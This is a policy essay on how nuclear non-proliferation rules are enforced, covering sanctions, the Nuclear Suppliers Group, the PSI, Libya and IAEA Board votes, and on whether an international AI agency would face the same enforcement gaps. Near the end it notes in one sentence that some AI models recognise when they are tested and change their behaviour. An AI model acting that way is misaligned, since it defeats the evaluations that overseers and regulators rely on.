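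| Measure | Who decides | What the target loses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| American secondary sanctions | The president and the Treasury, under acts of Congress | Foreign buyers, banks and shippers | Firms with no American business, or firms that Washington does not want to punish |
| EU sanctions | All EU member governments, unanimously | European trade and banking | One member can block them; trade can move elsewhere |
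| Nuclear export controls | Each exporting government | Reactors, fuel and specialised parts | Black markets and home-made equipment |
| Interception of cargo | The state that controls the port or the ship's registration | The cargo | Government ships and aircraft |
| IAEA penalties | The Board or the General Conference | Technical aid or membership rights | States that need neither |

### Secondary sanctions and SWIFT

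Ordinary sanctions bind the people and companies of the country that imposes them. The United States had banned nearly all its own trade with Iran in 1995, so it had little left to cut off. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign firms that trade with the target, forcing them to choose between that trade and their business in the United States. Banks are especially vulnerable because most dollar payments pass through American banks. In 2010 and 2011 Congress passed laws that threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American banking system if they handled certain payments for Iran. The 2011 law exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil, which gave importers such as Japan and South Korea a reason to buy less each year.

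The Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited companies from supplying financial messaging services to Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. The main supplier was SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reports that about 30 banks were due to lose access two days after the decision, and that SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". A bank without SWIFT can still move money, but more slowly and at greater cost, and Iran turned to barter, gold and currency dealers.

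SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the JCPOA took effect. When President Trump restored American sanctions in 2018, the European Union still supported the deal and forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. SWIFT also suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without an order from the EU. In 2019 the E3 set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

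China has been harder to influence. In 2012 the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from American banks for dealing with Iran. The bank kept handling Iranian payments, since the United States had little more to threaten it with. A large Chinese bank would have much more to lose, but punishing one would also disrupt American trade with China.

Washington faced this problem again in August 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. He threatened sanctions on countries that kept doing business with Iran after a deadline (Mitchell, 2026, *China Faces New U.S. Pressure over Iran Sanctions*). The announcement came weeks before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to visit Washington. The Treasury penalised nearly 60 people, companies and ships on the day of the announcement. According to a Reuters report cited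 in the state-run Global Times (Wang and Qi, 2026, *US unveils new sanction intended to strangle Iran's economy*), the targets included businesses in China and a cooking-oil refinery in France, but none of the Chinese financial institutions suspected of handling Iran's oil trade. Analysts told CBS News that Iran would probably survive the campaign unless the US imposed meaningful sanctions on China (*If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran*, 2026).

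Shalal (2026), *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*, reports that on 2 December the Treasury said the campaign was working and that it planned more measures. But the United States was also running a naval blockade, and an earlier Treasury announcement, *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector*, said that Iran had no oil at sea beyond it. If so, the blockade may deserve more credit than the sanctions.

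### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Export controls are meant to work before a state has the equipment to make a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had not joined the NPT and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards, so the Board had no breach to report. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger, then US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The United States then invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. These talks became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members.

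The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains the group's export rules. A buyer must promise peaceful use, protect what it receives against theft and not pass it on without the supplier's consent. To buy reactors, fuel or other specifically nuclear goods, a non-nuclear-weapon state must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. A separate list covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Each government decides on its own exports, but members are supposed to report refusals to one another so that a buyer cannot simply try another supplier. Since 2004, members have also been able to block exports of unlisted goods they suspect are meant for a weapons programme.

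The group took a long time to reach this point. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that France refused to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and that the members did not meet between 1977 and 1991. Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying parts for centrifuges. As early as 1976, British officials had information that it was looking for inverters, which supply electricity at the high frequencies that centrifuges need. Other kinds of inverters are common in industry, and the group had not agreed to control inverters. Britain restricted its own exports and approached other supplier countries one at a time, but only some of them controlled such goods. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

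The discoveries in Iraq prompted the group to meet again. France, which was joining the NPT, dropped its objection, and in 1992 the members adopted both the dual-use list and the requirement for full safeguards. By then Pakistan could enrich uranium itself, and the head of its programme, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was selling the technology abroad. Export controls make a programme slower and more expensive, but they cannot remove knowledge or equipment that a country already has.

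Members can also ignore the rules, which are voluntary. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India although 32 of the group's 34 members had said the sale would contradict Russia's commitments. A powerful member can also get the rules changed. In 2008, after three years of American pressure, the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India was still outside the NPT and its nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The NSG decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. China has since used that power to keep India out of the group.

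### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 North Korean missiles to Yemen. The boarding was legal because North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name, but neither Spain nor the United States had any legal ground for taking the missiles, so they let the ship go. *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (Nikitin, 2018) describes this as one reason President George W. Bush launched the initiative five months later.

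The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a political commitment to help intercept weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods. It has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers. Its members practise searches together, share intelligence and look for ways to use existing laws. For example, a government can search a ship in its own port for breaking customs rules, even if it had no legal power to search the same ship at sea. The PSI had 116 participating states in 2025, according to a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for an exercise that year.

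On the high seas, inspectors usually need permission from the country where a ship is registered to board it. By 2018 the United States had signed agreements to speed up permission with 11 countries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest registries. The agreements typically give the country two hours to refuse a boarding. Permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo, and the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) does not apply to government ships or aircraft. Pakistan reportedly used a military plane to collect missile parts from North Korea in 2002, a flight that nobody could have intercepted under the PSI. China and Pakistan had not joined the initiative by 2018.

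The initiative's results are hard to measure because governments keep most operations secret. In July 2006 an American official said it had helped stop more than 30 shipments, some of them bound for Iran's missile and heavy-water programmes. Nikitin points out that these interceptions might have happened anyway, since the United States was already cooperating with other countries to stop such cargo. American officials most often cited the case of a shipment to Libya.

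### How Libya gave up its weapons programme

Libya had joined the NPT but was secretly buying centrifuges and weapon designs from Khan's network. It was also trying to end its isolation. The Security Council had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and lifted them in September 2003 after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the victims' families. Separate American sanctions still kept American oil companies out of the country.

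Secret talks about Libya's weapons began in the spring of 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi's envoys dealt with British and American intelligence, and the IAEA took no part. By autumn Libya had still not set a date for British and American experts to visit its weapons sites, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, would be carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German authorities contacted the owner, who diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto after it had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya. Officials found the parts there in early October, although the ship's manifest did not list them. Libya then let the first American experts in, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its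 nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

The Bush administration presented the seizure as a triumph for the PSI. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes John Wolf, a former assistant secretary of state, as saying that the operation was "separate" and grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. Dawn reported that the administration was divided over how much the seizure had influenced Gaddafi, although one senior official thought it had sped up the talks.

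The seizure helps explain the timing, because it showed Libya that the two governments knew about purchases it had been hiding. It does not explain why Libya was negotiating at all. Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons with the Clinton administration in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. Relief from American sanctions was probably the more lasting motive, and fear after the attack on Iraq may have made it more urgent. Britain and the United States were well placed to make a deal because they did not need the Council's approval to reward Libya. The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004.

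The Board took up the case after Libya had agreed to disarm. Its resolution of 10 March 2004, attached to *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (Annan, 2004), recorded that Libya had breached its safeguards agreement over an extended period. Once the Board called this non-compliance, Article XII.C of the Statute required it to report the case to the Security Council. But Libya had given inspectors unrestricted access and was already dismantling its programme with American and British help. The Board reported the case "for information purposes only", which allowed it to follow the Statute without asking the Council to penalise a government that had confessed. A request for sanctions would have made it riskier for other governments to confess.

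The Council met for four minutes in April. In a statement reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya’s Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004), it praised Libya and hoped that the decision would "enhance the security of that country".

#### Gaddafi's fall

Seven years later Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, and the Council authorised force to protect civilians. Russia and China abstained. The United States and Britain, which had negotiated Libya's disarmament, joined the bombing campaign that followed, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011. Russia and China complained that the intervention had gone far beyond protecting civilians.

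That March, North Korea's foreign ministry had called the disarmament deal a trick to make Libya defenceless before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also cited Gaddafi's decision as a mistake. In 2018 John Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, recommended Libya as a model for North Korea, and North Korea threatened to cancel its first summit with Trump.

The lesson was convenient for both governments. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan uprising began, and the intervention was a response to the rebellion, not a punishment for Libya's earlier weapons programme. Libya was also far from having a bomb in 2003. But Gaddafi's critics in Pyongyang and Tehran could make their case without showing that disarmament caused his downfall. Disarming had not protected him, and two governments that had welcomed him back in 2004 later helped his enemies.

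### The IAEA's own penalties in use

North Korea's response to losing its non-medical aid in June 1994 was out of proportion to the small sum involved. In a diplomatic note reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), the country's foreign minister called the cut "sanctions" that had jeopardised its supreme interests, and announced that North Korea was leaving the Agency.

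In July, according to the IAEA, officials kept inspectors out of the plant that made reactor fuel and the store for fresh fuel, citing the withdrawal as a reason for refusing inspections they had accepted in February. They let inspectors into both in September, after progress in talks with the United States. The Board's penalty had therefore made inspections harder, and American diplomacy had restored some of the lost access.

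The cuts to Iran's aid in 2007 were larger but less independent. Resolution 1737 had told the Agency to limit its help to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, along with some work on light-water reactors. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) sorted the 55 projects open to Iran accordingly:

- 33 could continue, including work on cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease and safety at the Bushehr power plant;
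- 12 had mixed purposes, so the Secretariat would approve only specific activities;
- 10 had to stop, including help with planning new nuclear power stations and setting up a nuclear technology centre.

The United States and France had wanted deeper cuts, while developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement had opposed them, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid*. The Board approved the Secretariat's list by consensus on 8 March. Governments found it easier to agree because they could say they were carrying out a Council decision. Iran stayed in the Agency and kept enriching uranium, which did not depend on any of the projects.

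### The price of avoiding the veto

Measures outside the Council can be quick and precise. The EU's ban on financial messaging services took effect the day EU governments adopted it. Britain and the United States could bargain with Libya in secret over sanctions that Washington could lift by itself, without involving the thirteen other governments on the Council.

However, the same governments also decide which violations to overlook, so a state with a powerful protector can avoid punishment without anyone casting a veto. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It waived most of them in September 2001, when it wanted support for its war in Afghanistan, even though neither country had renounced its weapons. China's banks escaped the penalties of August 2026 although China was Iran's main oil customer.

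A government that can lift its sanctions quickly has more to offer in a negotiation, but it can restore them just as quickly, as the United States did with Iran in 2018. Any state negotiating with Washington now has to consider whether the next president will honour the agreement. Council sanctions, by contrast, can be hard to lift, since a single permanent member can keep them in force after the target has complied.

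Measures taken outside the Council worked best against Iran when the Council had already acted. SWIFT's chief executive attributed the 2012 cut-off of Iranian banks to "international and multilateral" action, and Asian governments that depended on Iranian oil agreed to buy less of it. After 2018 the United States could still frighten companies into leaving Iran, but it could no longer persuade most governments that companies should leave.

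## Whether nuclear-armed states can legitimately enforce the rules on others

The five governments with a Security Council veto are also the only five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. They promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament, and more than fifty years later they still have the weapons. They can block action against themselves and any state they want to protect. Critics conclude that they have no right to punish others for breaking the treaty. The critics are largely right that the treatment is unequal, but alliances and national interests explain more about how governments have voted than this complaint does.

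### The unequal bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that meet this definition are also the Security Council's permanent members. This overlap was not planned, since governments signed the UN Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test.

Article VI of the NPT commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary safeguards agreements, which let them exclude military sites, so their arsenals cannot put them in breach of those agreements. Even if the IAEA Board did report one of them, that state could veto the Security Council's response. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends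 a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

Courts have not enforced nuclear disarmament obligations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split 8 to 8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

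The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have made some progress on disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their stockpiles. But China has been expanding its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### South Korea and Egypt

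In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. Its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. According to the Arms Control Association, the government said senior officials had not known. The government also lobbied hard against being reported to the Security Council. Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to council* quotes South Korea's vice foreign minister as calling its non-proliferation record "exemplary beyond any doubt".

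The journalist Gareth Porter, citing The Washington Post, writes in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened to undermine his re-election. ElBaradei reported it anyway. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the Board's chairman called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern", but said that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing. He also welcomed South Korea's corrective action. The Board made no finding of non-compliance.

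Porter thinks the Board should have treated South Korea like Iran. South Korea had enriched uranium to a higher level than Iran had then admitted reaching, but Iran had been secretly building an industrial enrichment plant, which was far more serious than a laboratory experiment. The Board's decision on South Korea is harder to justify when compared with its treatment of Romania and Libya. It had reported Romania to the Security Council for one-seventh as much plutonium as in South Korea's case, and had reported Libya eight months before the South Korean decision. Both reports were for information only, and the Board could have reported South Korea the same way. South Korea's alliance with the United States is the most likely reason it did not.

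Egypt's breaches were milder. It had failed to declare some nuclear material and facilities, and irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium. Inspectors found no enrichment or separated plutonium. Egypt received large amounts of American military aid and was also a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. So neither of the Board's main camps had much reason to press for a finding.

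### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172. The resolution condemned the tests, demanded an end to them, and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Neither country has tested since, but both kept building weapons, and the Council never followed up. Each country now has roughly 170 or more warheads.

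India and Pakistan had no comprehensive safeguards agreements for the IAEA Board to enforce, but the Security Council could have given both countries a binding order, as it later did with Iran. Instead, the United States waived its own sanctions on both, and nuclear exporters later exempted India from their rules.

Israel has faced even less pressure. In 2009 the IAEA's General Conference voted 49 to 45 to urge Israel to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its facilities, but a similar resolution failed the next year. Iran gained a further grievance in 2025, when Israel and the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, bombed its safeguarded sites.

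### Can unequal enforcement be justified?

Unequal rules are not necessarily illegitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI governance systems and includes the IAEA as an analogy. It uses two tests that help here: whether an institution justifies its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could reasonably accept, and whether those people have an effective way to contest the decisions.

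Defenders of the NPT have a good answer to the objection that nuclear-armed states are enforcing a rule they do not follow themselves. States chose to join an openly unequal treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Iran ratified it in 1970 under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic has stayed in. Non-nuclear states also benefit from one another's restraint. Saudi Arabia is safer if Iran has no bomb, whether or not the United States keeps its own. A U.S. breach of Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, would not release Iran from its safeguards agreement, which is a separate treaty with the IAEA.

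However, non-nuclear states consented to the treaty in return for the promise of disarmament. Its 1995 extension came with a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which governments have never achieved. By agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, non-nuclear states also gave up the chance to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers did not keep their promise.

The second test is harder to pass. A state has no obvious way to appeal a Board finding, and no majority can overrule a veto. The Council does need the great powers, as defenders of this arrangement usually argue, because sanctions and force mean little without them, and trying to enforce a decision against one of them could start a major war. This justifies giving them a central role, but it does not justify letting them excuse their friends. Excusing South Korea was unnecessary, since a report to the Council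 for information would have done little more than embarrass it.

### Whether the objection changes votes

Findlay wrote in 2016 that support on the Board for findings of non-compliance had "steadily declined". He saw this as evidence of a growing split between Western and non-aligned governments. But he also suggested that cases had become more technical, that the evidence was often ambiguous, and that accused states had begun to support one another. The table gives votes on findings and reports as a share of all 35 members, including those that did not vote.

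| Vote | In favour | Share of the Board | Abstentions | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28 | 80% | 4 | Russia for, China against |
| North Korea, 2003 | 31 | 89% | 2 | China for, Russia abstained |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 63% | 12 | Both abstained |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 77% | 5 | Both for |
| Syria, 2011 | 17 | 49% | 11 | Both against |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 54% | 11 | Both against |
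| Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 66% | 8 | Both against |

Support fell unevenly between 2003 and 2011 and has since partly recovered. Most of the change came from abstentions. The nuclear powers' privileges were the same throughout, so they alone cannot explain the swings. In November 2011, five months after the Syrian vote, the Board criticised Iran by 32 votes to 2 with 1 abstention. That text was milder, and Russia and China had agreed to it.

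Other governments do not always follow Russia and China. In June 2022, 30 Board members backed a resolution telling Iran to cooperate, although both countries opposed it. A similar resolution got only 20 votes in June 2024, a year before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Changes in the Board's membership may explain part of that drop. Anger at Western support for Israel's war in Gaza may explain some of the rest, but there is little direct evidence of this because the Board meets in private and many governors never explain their votes.

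Support on the Board for acting against Iran rose by four votes between November 2025 and September 2026, despite the attacks on the country. The same 35 governments cast these votes, because the Board's membership changes only after the General Conference each September. If the objection strongly influenced votes, the attacks should have made governments less willing to act against Iran. Support might still have risen further without the attacks.

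The 2005 and 2006 votes on Iran show some of the motives states had for abstaining or voting in favour. Brazil and South Africa both abstained in September 2005. Brazil had an enrichment programme, and South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, wanted to keep the right to enrich, so both had reason to fear a precedent. India, a leading non-aligned state with its own bomb, voted against Iran both times while it was negotiating a nuclear deal with the United States. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi warned that Congress would reject the deal if India did not support reporting Iran to the Security Council.

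Egypt's influence on the February 2006 resolution is the best evidence that the complaint of double standards can matter. Egypt wanted the resolution to mention a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an indirect reference to Israel's arsenal. The sponsors added the passage, and Egypt voted to report Iran even though the passage had no practical effect.

### What the objecting governments say

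Iran makes the broadest complaint. In October 2026, it accused the Council of a double standard, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections*, 2026). After the Board's September vote, Iran's mission in Vienna objected that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Statute requires only a majority, so the objection was political rather than legal.

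Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in June that the United States was trying to shift responsibility "from the aggressor to the victim", according to Shafirko's report for the Russian state news site Vesti, *Россия, КНР и Нигер выступили против резолюции МАГАТЭ по Ирану*. In March he had complained that the IAEA did not condemn the 2025 strikes. China told the General Assembly in October that it had vetoed the Iran panel to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", Global Issues reports.

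Russia and China base these objections on American conduct, not on the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, which they share. They already had those privileges when they voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 and on North Korea until 2017. Their relations with Washington have changed since then, and Russia now buys North Korean weapons. Alliance politics therefore better explains their vetoes, even where their criticism of the United States is fair.

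The 2026 NPT Review Conference, where members assessed how the treaty is working, is harder to interpret. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's non-compliance.

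Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a single regional dispute and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional issues. That fits the earlier failures. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. But the 2026 dispute, over whether two nuclear-armed states may bomb safeguarded sites, is also about the treaty's fairness. The conference's president reported difficulties with more than one section of the text, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds continuing divisions over disarmament as well as non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

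### Refusing new obligations

Little evidence suggests that unequal treatment causes states to break their safeguards agreements. North Korea cited South Korea's experiments as a reason for delaying talks in 2004, but it had restarted its own reactor the year before. Most governments that resent the nuclear powers' privileges have kept their agreements. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons and requires non-nuclear members to keep at least their existing safeguards.

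The objection has more influence when inspectors need new powers, because the additional protocol is voluntary. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil declared that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused the protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty. Both governments may also have other reasons to limit inspections, and both can refuse the protocol without breaking a rule or facing a Board vote. As a result, the IAEA is less likely to find an undeclared plant in either country.

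## Whether an international AI agency would have the same weakness

Since 2023, technology executives, academics and UN officials have proposed an "IAEA for AI", an international agency that would check how companies and governments develop the most powerful AI systems. Most of these proposals describe what inspectors would examine but leave open who would punish a violation. The IAEA has the same gap, and it could be wider for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, either of which could veto a Security Council response.

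### The proposals and what they assume

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA has no comparable power to restrict a civil nuclear programme under an ordinary safeguards agreement. But Altman and his colleagues did not say who would act if a developer or its government ignored the authority.

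António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea a month later, while noting that only member states could create such an agency. The Pope also supported it. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that critics attacked the suggestion before anyone had developed it into a substantive proposal. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, then proposed an agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries share the benefits of AI. Unlike most other advocates, he also proposed a penalty. Governments would allow exports of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules.

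The 2026 proposals are vaguer about enforcement. In February Altman told a summit in Delhi that the world might need an IAEA-like body that could "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). In September Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called on governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she acknowledged the Security Council's paralysis was a problem, but said its members should cooperate. She did not commit to trying to change which countries hold a veto.

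On 23 November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. Neither that report nor The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions penalties.

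AI companies have meanwhile turned towards bodies led by the United States. In July Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan that included independent testing and an American-led body (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). By September their companies were working on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Such a body might discipline American companies, but it would have no authority over Chinese ones.

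### What UN bodies can do now

No UN body can inspect or punish an AI developer. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on non-military AI, but its reports may not prescribe policy. The forum lets governments exchange views. Neither can demand access to a company's models or data centres (large buildings full of chips used to train and run AI).

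The Security Council could in principle order AI inspections under Chapter VII, as it ordered weapons inspections in Iraq, but any permanent member could veto the order. The United States also seems unlikely to accept a new agency. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that it may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global structures for governing AI. A researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

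### Violators with a veto

None of the six states that the Board of Governors has reported to the Council had a veto. Russia and China protected Iran and Syria from new penalties, but that protection was not permanent, since Russia and China had earlier voted for sanctions on Iran. If an AI agency also relied on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto any sanctions against themselves without relying on another country.

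Abolishing the veto would not solve this problem, because other governments would still have to impose the sanctions, and few could afford to stop trading with the United States or China. The NPT avoided this difficulty by exempting the five nuclear powers from its main prohibition. An AI agreement that exempted the two leading AI powers would leave out most of the systems it was meant to control.

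Nuclear diplomacy suggests why those two powers might refuse to join. One of the 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. It also explains that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China could object for the same reason to an American-led AI body, such as the global coalition on AI safety that OpenAI called for in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

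Critics of the analogy often add that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about AI. The Baruch Plan's failure weakens this contrast, because the United States and the Soviet Union recognised the danger but still did not trust each other. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He may be right, but a government that sees AI as a source of military power may be less willing to let foreign inspectors examine it.

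New START, the expired treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, is a closer precedent than the IAEA for inspecting a permanent member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it broke down. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022, and the United States formally accused it of non-compliance the following January. Russia then suspended its participation, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits, but neither could inspect the other's forces. The American accusation led to only one penalty, the loss of Russia's own inspection rights.

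### When the violator is a company

The IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with governments, which are responsible for everything that happens on their territory, but private companies build most advanced AI. Belfield thinks an international AI agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. Others have proposed that the agency certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies. A company's violation would then count as its government's failure to supervise it.

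A finding against a company could be easier to enforce than one against a state. A government can fine a company, prosecute its managers or shut down its data centres, but nobody has similar authority over a government. South Korea's undeclared experiments are a rough parallel, since the government itself reported its scientists' work.

Pakistan's handling of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who sold centrifuge technology to Libya and others, shows how national enforcement can fail. When his network was exposed in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the government never let foreign investigators question him directly. Khan had built the enrichment programme behind Pakistan's bomb, so punishing him would have been politically difficult, and a trial might have revealed what the army knew. The United States or China could be just as protective of an AI company that supplied its armed forces.

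### Months instead of years

Belfield notes that the most capable AI systems take months to train. The Board and the Council have usually taken much longer to respond to a nuclear violation.

| Case | Starting point | Time until the Board's report | Sanctions in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Request for a special inspection | 51 days | None |
| Iran, 2002–06 | Public exposure of Natanz | About three and a half years | After four years and four months |
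| Syria, 2007–11 | Israeli air strike | Three years and nine months | None |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Finding of non-compliance | Fifteen months | None |

The North Korean case shows that the Board can act within weeks if governments want it to, but even that might be too slow. In 1994 North Korea destroyed the evidence in its reactor fuel within weeks, and the Council issued only one statement in that time. A company could similarly finish a prohibited training run before diplomats agreed on the wording of a resolution.

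A late penalty can also achieve less against AI than against a nuclear programme. Iran took centrifuges out of service and shipped enriched uranium abroad under the JCPOA, more than a decade after its programme became public. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. According to a study in Hatz's review, releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Sanctions could not recall the copies, though they might still deter the next violation.

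More time is available if inspectors start before training does, while developers are still assembling chips and electricity on a large scale. Belfield cites a forecast that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. He would require companies to notify their governments before they begin training, and eventually to get approval. The details of such a rule matter, as Iran showed when it used its 180-day notice rule to defend its silence about Natanz. Belfield concedes that his approach would be less useful if developers learned to train powerful systems with much less computing power or across many sites.

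### What inspectors could prove

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, count centrifuges and find traces of enrichment on a wall years later. Rost argues that AI has no equivalent, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which a centrifuge cannot do.

Rost's contrast is slightly overstated. The IAEA cannot prove a negative either, as it warned over Iraq in 1998, but it can draw firm conclusions about the material a state has declared. An AI tester may remain unsure even about a model it is testing.

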